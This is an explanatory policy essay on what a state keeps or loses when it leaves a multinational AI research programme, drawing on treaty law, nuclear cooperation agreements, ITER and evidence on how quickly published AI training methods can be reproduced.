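# What a State Keeps After Leaving a Joint AI Research Programme

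## What members of a joint AI programme receive, and which parts can be withdrawn

In a joint AI research programme, several states fund and run AI research together under an international agreement. The members contribute money, computers, data or scientists. In return they get time on shared computers, use of the models the programme builds, its scientific results, experience for their researchers and possibly a share of its income. When a state's membership ends, the remaining members can withdraw only some of these benefits. They can cut off its computing time the same day, but its scientists will still know the training methods they learned.

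*Exit* is the end of a state's membership, and the *leaver* is that state. A *recallable benefit* is one that the other members can stop the leaver from using. A *retained benefit* is one that the leaver can keep using whatever the other members do. The distinction matters to a state considering joining, which wants to know what it would have left if the arrangement broke down, and to a state that brings most of the technology, which wants to know what it could never get back.

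### How an AI model is made and used

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called *weights*. During training, computers process huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's outputs are good. The finished weights are stored as a file. Anyone who has that file and computers powerful enough to run it has a working model, and does not need the data or the scientists that produced it.

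Training a leading model takes a *computing cluster*, which is many thousands of specialised chips wired together to work on one task. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware of the leading cluster at $3 billion in 2025 and projects nearly $21 billion for 2028. It projects that the cost of a single training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion over the same years, but warns that such estimates are rough. These costs are the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. The cost of running the finished model grows with the number of users in each country, because each answer uses a little computing. The economic case for a joint programme is that states can split the fixed cost of training and each pay for their own use.

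With *hosted access*, the model runs on computers that someone else operates. The user sends questions and receives answers over a network, but never receives the weights. Software usually connects to such a service through an application programming interface, or API. The operator can close the connection at any time, as happened to foreign users of the American company Anthropic's models in 2026.

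### What exists, and three proposals

As of December 2026, no states shared frontier models (the most capable of the day) through a joint programme. The closest equivalent was the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven countries back the non-profit laboratory, which is to combine public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). It had not yet opened. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* put the expected start in the second quarter of 2027 and initial funding at more than €1 billion.

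Other arrangements pool less. Canada is joining Europe's network of supercomputers (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking runs that network, and its members share computing (TechSpot, 2026, *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance that doesn't depend*). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, but the organisation's stated purpose is cooperation and governance (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*).

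The evidence on more ambitious programmes comes from proposals. The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft treaty. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan copies Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a worldwide communications satellite system. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and of the votes. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would share 15 per cent, and later members, companies and cooperative non-members could hold the rest. Private companies would build the models under contract, but the organisation would own them, and the founding members would each hold part of the encrypted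 weights. A member would get profits in proportion to its investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. In return, it would need the organisation's approval for any training run of its own above 10^27 arithmetic operations.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses the Joint Strike Fighter programme as a precedent. Allies of the United States paid to join tiers that set how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft. Belfield's AI version is a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security, and the US government would make the decisions after consulting its partners. The project could host the finished model centrally and give members API access, or it could send the weights to a licensed company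 or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares sending out the weights to shipping uranium from a central enrichment plant to many power stations, and wants inspectors to monitor the licensed bodies for copying.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that excludes the United States and China, which by their count control about 75 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with real strength in AI but too small to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool computing, talent and data, concentrate the work in a few core facilities and share research findings regularly. The founders would choose whether the partnership licenses its models, hosts them centrally or releases them openly, although the blueprint assumes licences for illustration.

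That open choice matters a good deal for exit. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership largely because a foreign provider can degrade or cut off its service. A programme that delivered everything by hosted access would expose its members to a similar risk from one another.

### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three kinds of benefit that states can share. The first is the *resources* for developing AI, which are computing, technical talent, data and information about how to train models. The second is *access* to finished systems, through applications, APIs or downloadable weights. The third is the *financial proceeds*. The report concerns sharing with other countries in general, and poorer ones in particular, but its categories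 also apply to what members of a joint programme receive.

These categories follow the stages of production, and each includes some benefits that can be withdrawn and some that a departing member keeps. Among the resources, a provider can reduce or end a user's cloud computing at any time, but it cannot take back a training procedure that engineers in another country have read and understood. Similarly, a provider can cut off access to a hosted model but not to one that a member has downloaded. Dennis and colleagues observe that some modes of access make it practically impossible to recall AI capabilities once they have spread widely, even if a safety problem comes to light. Future funding can be withheld, but a member keeps the payments it has already received.

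Intelsat, a joint programme that actually operated, gave its members some benefits that could be withdrawn and others that could not. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists what members received under the 1964 agreements: satellite service, returns on their capital, contracts where their firms were competitive, and free access to all inventions and technical data. They could also own and operate earth stations. Intelsat could withdraw satellite service but could not take back technical data it had delivered. Earth stations were harder to classify because they belonged to members and stood on their soil but could not carry calls without a satellite, and Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade.

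### Three questions that test for recallability

The earth station suggests that ownership is a poor guide. Three questions do better:

1. Who physically holds the thing?
2. Can it be copied without trace?
3. Does its use need continuing service from the other members?

In the simple cases, a departing state loses access to what other members hold, such as a data centre in another country. Model weights are harder to withdraw because they can be copied. If the state returns a disk that holds them, nobody can show from the disk alone that it kept no other copy. A state can also lose the use of equipment in its own buildings if that equipment depends on continuing service from others. For example, Belfield describes a proposed chip with a small extra processor that needs a cryptographic certificate from another party. The chip slows down or stops if the certificate is not regularly renewed.

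The remaining members can therefore withdraw a benefit if using it depends on a service they provide, or if they hold it and the departing state cannot have secretly copied it. The departing state keeps all other benefits. The table applies this rule to a departing state that does not host the programme's computers.

| Benefit | Who holds it | Can it be copied without trace? | Does use need the others' service? | After exit |
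|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | The state or body that runs the cluster | No, there is nothing to copy | Yes | Recallable; results already computed stay with the leaver |
| Hosted access | The operator of the model | Answers can, the weights cannot | Yes | Recallable; saved answers stay |
| Weights delivered to a member | The member | Yes | No, if it has suitable chips | Retained |
| Papers | Every reader | Yes | No | Retained |
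| Code | Every member that has downloaded it | Yes | No, though updates stop | Retained, but it ages |
| Know-how | The people who do the work | It spreads through teaching and practice, which leave little record | No | Retained while those people keep working |
| Trained people | Nobody; they choose where to live | Does not apply | No | Retained if they work in the leaver's territory |
| Profit shares | The programme, until it pays | No | Yes, each payment is a new act | Future payments recallable, past ones retained |

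Some rows would change depending on how the benefit is delivered. Computing time can be withdrawn, but Belfield also suggests that the project could sell or transfer its older chips to licensed bodies in member states, and ordinary chips keep working after a state leaves. The row for trained people applies only if they stay in the country, and they often do not. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, so a state can pay to train a scientist who then moves abroad.

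A benefit that a state keeps can also lose much of its value when it loses one that can be withdrawn. Model weights are useless without chips to run them, and a training method is of limited use to a state that cannot assemble a cluster. Dennis and colleagues argue that large amounts of one AI resource may achieve little without the others. In Forethought's draft treaty, the right to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership. A state that left with a perfect copy of a model might therefore have only its existing hardware to run it on, and that hardware would fall further behind each year.

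If the *host state*, the one on whose territory the computers stand, leaves, it keeps the computing time and hosted access, and the remaining members lose them. Under Belfield's plan, an American exit would leave the United States with the clusters and its allies with whatever they had already received. To guard against this, Forethought's plan puts half of the computing in the United States and half in other founding states, and gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. A kill switch can stop a host from using machines it has seized, but it doesn't let anyone else use them.

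### Withdrawal, expulsion and suspension

How a state leaves affects how much it can take with it. In a *withdrawal*, the state chooses to leave, usually after a notice period, and it may keep a member's access until that period ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for a treaty that caps the computing used in training. That is how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. It is also a relatively short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke wants signatories to have time to stay ahead of a rival outside the treaty. In a research programme, four months would also give a departing member time to copy files and question its returning staff, unless the other members reduced its access on the day it gave notice.

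In an *expulsion*, the other members decide, and they can close the state's accounts before announcing the decision. The expelled state has less time to prepare, although a government in a serious dispute with its partners may well expect the decision. *Suspension* stops some or all benefits while the state legally remains a member. The other members can lift it later, but an indefinite suspension amounts to exit. Suspension affects only benefits that can be withdrawn, so the state keeps its papers, code and scientists.

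Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on any of the three. Its nearest provisions let members, by a two-thirds vote, refuse an applicant or rule that a non-member is no longer in good standing. MacAskill presents the text as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong, so the omission probably doesn't reflect a decision to bind members permanently. Without such a clause, the general law of treaties would apply. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Article 54 permits withdrawal at any time if all the parties consent. A member that wanted to leave without that consent would have an uncertain case. Belfield, by contrast, assumes that allies "could always withdraw participation" and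 expects that possibility to make Washington listen to them.

Doubt about whether a state can legally leave may not stop it from leaving. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, Finke notes, but North Korea considers itself out. The lack of a withdrawal clause would cause more trouble over the terms of departure. A state that left but kept to the training limit might still qualify for the API access and small profit share that Forethought's plan offers to non-members in good standing. The draft has no rule on whether that state would keep the equity it had paid for, sell it back or forfeit it. If the members added a rule allowing expulsion by a two-thirds vote, the United States could block its own expulsion with its 52 per cent of the vote.

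## Legal duties to return what a state received

Under Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that leaves a treaty keeps what it received as a member, unless the treaty provides otherwise. When a treaty ends, the parties no longer have to perform it, but they keep "any right, obligation or legal situation" that arose from carrying it out earlier. The same rule applies when one state withdraws from a multilateral treaty, from the day its withdrawal takes effect. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, and treats much of it as customary law.

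Suppose a state receives a copy of the model weights from an AI programme, then leaves with one year's contribution unpaid. If the treaty transferred the copy outright, the state keeps it. The state still owes the overdue contribution, but nothing for later years.

The convention has a stricter rule for treaties that were never valid, for instance because one state tricked another into signing. Under Article 69, each party may require the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty. Article 70 contains no such right, even against a state expelled for misconduct. Under Article 60, the other parties can unanimously terminate a treaty with a member that has committed a material breach, and that member has no vote. They could claim reparation for harm caused by the breach, but the termination itself would not oblige the expelled state to give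 anything back.

Article 70 is less clear about whether conditions attached to a benefit still apply after exit. Suppose the members agreed to use the weights only for civilian purposes. A departing state could argue that this duty was part of performing the treaty and so ended on exit. The others could reply that the duty arose when they delivered the weights and so survives. Both readings are plausible, but a treaty can settle the matter by listing the duties that continue after exit.

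### Return rights in American nuclear agreements

American nuclear law contains the most developed return clause. The United States may export reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel only to partners that have a cooperation agreement with it under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) reports more than 20 such agreements with individual countries. By law, each agreement must contain nine terms unless the president grants an exemption.

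*Title 42* of the United States Code requires nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States a right of return, except in agreements with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The United States can require a partner to return the nuclear materials and equipment it received, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium it produced with them, if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive or ends a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are the inspections and accounts the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Leaving the cooperation agreement does not by itself trigger the right of return.

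Another of the nine terms requires the partner to guarantee that safeguards on the supplied goods will continue for as long as it holds them, even if either side terminates or suspends the agreement. This removes the doubt that Article 70 leaves about continuing duties for these goods.

The statute has a separate category for knowledge, *sensitive nuclear technology*, which the US–India agreement of 2007 defines as non-public information important to building or running plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make plutonium fuel. A partner must promise not to use such technology for any military purpose. If it builds a plant with the technology, the plant and the nuclear material made there come under all nine terms, including the right of return. The technology itself is not on the list of things to be returned, so the United States could demand plutonium made at such a plant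 but not the knowledge of how to build one.

Much nuclear knowledge falls outside section 123 agreements. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the United States needs such an agreement to share nuclear information only if it is *restricted data*, a legal category that covers weapon design, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and their use in generating energy. The category excludes anything the government has declassified. The Secretary of Energy separately authorises most transfers abroad of reactor designs, operating information and training.

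When governments do include information, they can define it narrowly, as in the agreement with India. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) covers information only if it is not public and both governments have designated and documented it as subject to the agreement. Information is no longer covered once someone legitimately publishes it. The agreement also allows training and exchanges of personnel, but much of what an engineer learns on a long visit would never appear in a document that the governments could designate.

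India also negotiated protections against having to return equipment. Varadarajan (2007) explains that the United States can demand the equipment back when it gives notice to end cooperation, but must then consult India and give special consideration to keeping India's reactors running. The two governments must also agree on compensation at fair market value, and the United States must pay it before removing anything, so a dispute over the price could delay the removal.

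The Indian commentator Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, dismissed the promised consultations as public relations. He also called the right of return "a dubious concept in international law", because it lets a supplier end cooperation retroactively. Much of the legal objection fails under Article 70, which allows parties to agree on different consequences, as India did. His political point is harder to answer, because a state that has built power stations around foreign fuel and equipment gives its supplier considerable leverage by accepting such a clause.

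The statutory right is also hard to use in practice, because it arises when a partner has tested a bomb or ended inspections, and a partner is least likely to let foreign engineers remove its fuel then. The Arms Control Association (2026) raises a similar worry about the newest section 123 agreement, which the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 and the administration sent to Congress for review in August. After a two-year joint study, the agreement could lead to an enrichment plant on Saudi soil. Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The association warns that Saudi Arabia could try to seize the plant if relations broke down.

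It also expects that knowledge could leak without any seizure, whether during the joint study, through questions from the Saudi nuclear regulator, or while Saudi Arabia prepares its declarations to the IAEA. According to the association, the United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, even in a black box. American policy on the most dangerous knowledge has relied on refusing to share it.

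### Proposals to change the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require a state that leaves to return what it received. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all members may cooperate on civilian nuclear energy. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must disclose those events, as Finke notes. Most members sign safeguards agreements that let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants, but these agreements remain in force only while the state belongs to the treaty. A state could therefore build a civilian nuclear industry with foreign help, then leave the treaty and end those inspections.

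North Korea's 2003 announcement that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made this a practical problem. At later review conferences, held about every five years, European and other governments proposed conditions on withdrawal. The milder version would keep everything a state had acquired for peaceful purposes under safeguards permanently. The stronger version would require the state to stop using what it had received from abroad, and then dismantle it or return it to the supplier. Some texts listed technology alongside material and equipment, although a state can't return the knowledge its engineers have gained.

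Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have resisted such conditions. They argue that the treaty already defines the right to withdraw and that new conditions would amend it without the proper procedure. In 2009 the United Nations Security Council encouraged exporting states, in Resolution 1887, to write return rights into their own supply agreements, covering material and equipment as well as any material produced with them. This is close to the section 123 formula and needs no change to the treaty.

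The 2026 review conference made no progress on this. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, proposed four versions of a final document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), but the treaty's 191 members could not agree on any of them. The main obstacle was a paragraph on Iran's failure to meet its obligations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Russia, China and Iran then blocked a modest text on improving the review process. After the conference closed, Viet called a third failure to reach consensus "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Because the conferences decide by consensus, a return rule would need the support of governments that might one day want to leave. An AI programme could avoid that difficulty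 by writing the rule into its founding treaty, before any member has reason to expect to leave.

### ITER lets its leavers keep their licences

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is closer to a joint AI programme than the nuclear supply agreements are, because its members build one expensive machine together and share the results. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) and contribute components, staff and money.

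Article 26 of the ITER Agreement allows any member except Euratom, the host party, to withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, as it had been by October 2017. The exit terms mostly concern what a departing member must still pay. It must still pay its contribution to the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its agreed share of the cost of dismantling it. The article also repeats, almost word for word, the rule in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* that withdrawal does not affect existing rights and obligations. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member.

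An annex on information and intellectual property goes further in the leaver's favour. A member that produces an invention in the course of the project must give the other members a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. The same kind of licence covers inventions by the ITER organisation's staff. Members can also obtain licences for commercial fusion, which the owner may revoke only if the licensee breaks its contract. Under Article 9 of the annex, all of these licences continue after a member withdraws, so a departing state and its former partners could keep using each other's inventions.

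The annex requires less sharing of knowledge that members had before the project or developed outside it, which remains its owner's property. Where a component contains trade secrets, the supplier must make sure that the ITER organisation can use them to build, operate and repair the machine. The supplier need only make its best efforts to sell the other members a licence or the finished part. Members can therefore deliver a component while keeping the method secret. The annex also counts know-how as property only if someone has documented it, so its rules do not cover a skill that an engineer has picked up on site.

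The agreement also requires the organisation to publish its scientific results, or make them widely available, after allowing a reasonable time to secure patents. A former member can then read them like anyone else.

One duty may still bind a state after it withdraws. Members may use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass them on to others for use in weapons. The agreement states that France will remain bound by this duty after it takes over the reactor for dismantling, but it has no equivalent sentence for a state that withdraws. The general clause on continuing obligations probably preserves the duty, but a government that wanted to escape it could argue otherwise. An AI treaty could prevent this dispute by including a sentence that says the duty continues after withdrawal.

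### Where return clauses stop

In these texts, the duty to return covers equipment and material. Governments control knowledge in other ways, by restricting its use, claiming the products made with it, or withholding it from the start. ITER's members, who wanted to spread fusion research, chose to make the sharing permanent.

A duty to return something works only if the state no longer has it after handing it over. A state that ships a tonne of enriched uranium abroad has a tonne less, and inspectors at both ends can weigh the cargo, but a state that sends back a technical report still has the information in it.

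Iran is a test case, although it was not leaving a joint programme and had built much of its expertise at home and through smuggling. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and to enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also moved thousands of centrifuges into storage monitored by the IAEA. These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb, and other governments could verify each of them.

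The Arms Control Association records that the United States left the deal in 2018 even though Iran was complying with it. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. It tested and ran more advanced centrifuges, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany later described the results of this research as irreversible knowledge gains. A new agreement could have sent the uranium abroad again and locked up the new machines, but it could not have removed what Iranian engineers had learned about building and running them.

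In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Israel killed several of the country's senior nuclear scientists. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told CBS News later that month that nobody could undo Iran's knowledge. He thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. He made that estimate from outside, and it depends on how many machines, parts and specialists survived. His claim about knowledge is narrower and more secure, since hundreds of trained people and years of records preserve a programme's methods when its buildings are destroyed.

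The strikes also weakened control over the material. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the strikes, and afterwards inspectors could not confirm where it was. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association still expected uncertainty in accounting for Iran's nuclear material. A state can return uranium, but its partners can check that it has returned everything only if they knew beforehand how much it had. Any return clause therefore depends on the members keeping an up-to-date inventory while they cooperate.

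### What an AI agreement could require

Chips are the easiest item to put in a return clause for AI. The members could list them by serial number, inspect them during membership and agree on a compensation formula in advance, so that a dispute over price would not delay their removal as it could in India. The clause would matter most for chips that the programme had lent or sold to members for their own data centres.

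Nuclear agreements under section 123 extend the right of return to plutonium that a partner made in a supplied reactor. An AI treaty could similarly extend the right to any model that a member trained on supplied chips, and could place models built with the programme's confidential methods under the same conditions of use. This would be much harder to enforce than the nuclear rule, because inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a known reactor has made, but a finished model may carry no clear sign of the chips or methods that produced it.

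Members could also name the storage media that hold the weights, such as sealed drives or complete servers. Returning these would remove the departing state's declared copies. This would work best if the hardware had prevented copying during membership, and much less well if engineers had been able to move the files to ordinary machines.

A *licence* is legal permission to use something, so the programme can end it without recovering any object. ITER's licences are permanent, but the members could instead grant licences that end when a state leaves. A company in that state that then sold a service based on the joint model could face lawsuits or import bans in the remaining members' markets. This would hurt firms with customers abroad, but it would have little effect on a ministry or an army that ran the model in secret on its own computers. Foreign courts also generally can't judge a state's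 official acts. Governments would pay less to join a programme if they might later lose the right to use its results, which may be why ITER's members chose permanent licences.

A duty to delete would cover weights, code and confidential documents that the leaver could not usefully hand back. The duty would bind a former member only if the treaty stated that it survives exit. Keeping the files would then breach international law, and the remaining members could demand compensation or suspend some of their own obligations to the leaver. The treaty could also require each member to criminalise unauthorised retention in its domestic law and to have named officials certify the deletion. Officials who signed a false statement would take a personal risk, at least while their government wanted the law enforced.

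A duty to return what a state received could not give the remaining members proof that the state had kept no copy, since a state can copy model weights without leaving a trace. The duty also could not cover what scientists remember, although a treaty can require them to keep it secret.

Members would also need somewhere to bring a complaint. ITER's agreement provides for consultation and mediation, but allows arbitration only if the parties to the dispute agree, so a former member could refuse. An AI treaty could make arbitration compulsory and keep that obligation in force after exit. A hostile government might still ignore the ruling. The remaining members would have more influence if they held something the departing state wanted, such as a deposit or the value of its shares, and released it only after returning officials had certified the deletion and inspectors had checked the declared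 machines.

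## Published methods and shared research results

A state that leaves a joint AI programme keeps the research results it has already received. *Codified knowledge* is the part of those results written down fully enough to pass on as text, code or data. In AI, it includes papers, training code, records of failed experiments, and data recipes, which explain where the training text came from and how engineers filtered it. It also includes evaluation suites, which are sets of test questions with programs to score the answers.

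A written method can be very detailed. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a model to work through problems in long chains of steps. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The paper gives the scoring rules, the number of attempts per question (16), the number of questions per training step (32) and the settings that control how fast the weights change.

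*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its reconstruction of DeepSeek's project that the company also reported two approaches it had abandoned early on, with its reasons. Many failures are never published. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, warns that papers may leave out a large amount of computing spent on unsuccessful experiments. A member that could read the programme's internal logs would know which experiments had failed and could avoid repeating them, even after it left.

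### Why published results give no reason to stay

Members, former members and states that never joined can all read a paper once the programme publishes it. A government that wants only the published results can get them without joining or paying.

Unpublished results give a state a reason to stay, because the other members can stop sending new ones to a state that leaves. If the programme shares each result with its members a year before publishing it, a state that leaves will learn of each later result a year after the members do. This delay matters most when the programme often produces important results that outsiders can't quickly find on their own. The departing state could also publish the results it already has, which would end the remaining members' head start on them.

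### The reproduction of reasoning models

A state can know that a method works without knowing how to carry it out. The fact that it works is much harder to keep from members, who will hear about a breakthrough even if they never see the code. The history of reasoning models suggests that knowing this can also be valuable.

OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, according to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The model worked through intermediate steps before answering and did especially well at mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI described the method only in general terms, saying it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in steps. Users could see the final answer and the length of the hidden reasoning, but not the reasoning itself, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024).

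This was enough for other researchers to start work. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), published in October, logs one team's steps from the day of the release. The team listed possible technical routes, studied OpenAI's examples of the model's reasoning and considered several ways to score each step. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) bases a research plan on OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning was the main technique. By December, *o1-Coder* (2024) listed 15 projects that were analysing or trying to replicate o1, six of them industrial releases. Their results varied, but none of the teams had to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, which is often the most expensive question to answer.

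DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, four months after o1 appeared. It rewarded an early version of its model only for correct answers in the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek may have trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the service, although o1's answers might still have been useful. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can catch up quickly once they know a method works, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any access to the original model.

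Publishing the full method made DeepSeek's results even easier to reproduce. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (April 2025) describes a wave of projects that had done so, at least in part. One used a model with only 7 billion weights, small enough for a modest laboratory. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on DeepSeek's method.

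AI agents may now be shortening the time between learning that something works and learning how. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison suggested that someone might spend millions of dollars on AI to find an unpublished solution to a mathematical problem first, just because they knew it existed. He compared this to software security, where people can set agents to search for a flaw. If he is right, a joint programme would gain less by withholding technical details from a member that knows the result. A state that left could have its own agents work on the missing steps if it had the computers to run them.

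### What a method is worth without the programme's computers

Researchers measure the value of a training method by how much computing it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing, its *compute-equivalent gain* is 2. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more computing than the old one.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish two kinds of advance. A *compute-independent* advance gives similar gains whether the developer has a little computing power or a lot. A *compute-dependent* advance gives large gains only with a lot of computing power, and with less it gives small gains or does harm. To test the distinction, they trained language models of two sizes and changed one technique at a time.

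| Technique | What it does | Gain with about 50 million weights | Gain with about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Rescales values inside the network | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of the words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares some internal values to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some earlier words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

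Layer normalisation and rotary position embedding helped at both model sizes. Multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model clearly less efficient but did little harm to the larger one. This fits the distinction, but the evidence is weak. Both models are tiny by current standards, neither form of attention reached a gain above 1, and the gains from the other two techniques shrank as the model grew.

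In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main improvements from a small model, separately and together, they could account for a factor of less than 10.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of increasing size with two designs, the transformer, which most current language models use, and the LSTM, which the transformer replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from a factor of about 8 at a modest performance target to 29 at a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divide computing between a bigger model and more data adds a factor of 3.7. They estimate a total gain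 of 3,360, and these two advances make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

Researchers had published both advances, so every developer could read about them, but those with the most computing power benefited most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, of about 10^16 operations, methods may have improved only about twentyfold over the whole period. A state that leaves with all the papers but few chips would be in a similar position to developers with little computing power.

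The exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument plausible but objects that the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, while its conclusions extend to about 10^23. The advantage might grow more slowly or faster beyond the tested range. The study also leaves out most of the effect of better data and all of the training that turns a basic model into a reasoning model.

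A method that a state can't use when it leaves may become useful later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough computing power to use it. In that case, a departing state would gain little from the programme's most advanced methods at first, and much more once it had built or rented a large cluster.

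A state with few computers may gain more from the programme's data recipe than from its model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data had cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a state could use the data recipe without adopting the model design. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn the good text even when poor text is mixed in. They also think that the main achievement of research on model design was to make very large training runs possible. Both points suggest that a small laboratory would gain more from the data recipe. But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they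 scored the models on fairly easy tests, so the factor of 12 may not hold for harder tasks.

The reasoning methods of 2025 also worked on small models. One team, which used a model with 7 billion weights, needed a trained model to start from, but anyone can download such models. A state that has left the programme could therefore apply a new reinforcement learning method to an open model without training a large one itself.

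A state that leaves could also keep developing new methods. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the first and longest stage of training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing behind the original research for each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. However, among innovations that needed significant computing, the amount grew about two and a half times a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 such chips. Barnett also counted only the experiments that papers reported, and later tests at full scale often needed much more computing than the original research.

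Those full-scale tests may be the most valuable thing in the programme's files. A small laboratory that tried sparse attention on the smaller of Sanderson's two models would have seen efficiency fall by almost half and might well have dropped the idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may fail to recognise an important advance until they have spent heavily on testing it. A departing state that kept the test results would already know which ideas succeed at scale without needing a large cluster to find them, though it would still need one to use them.

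### Safety research

AI safety research may deserve different treatment, because a leaver's use of it can protect the remaining members. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes what a state risks when it works on such research with a rival. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

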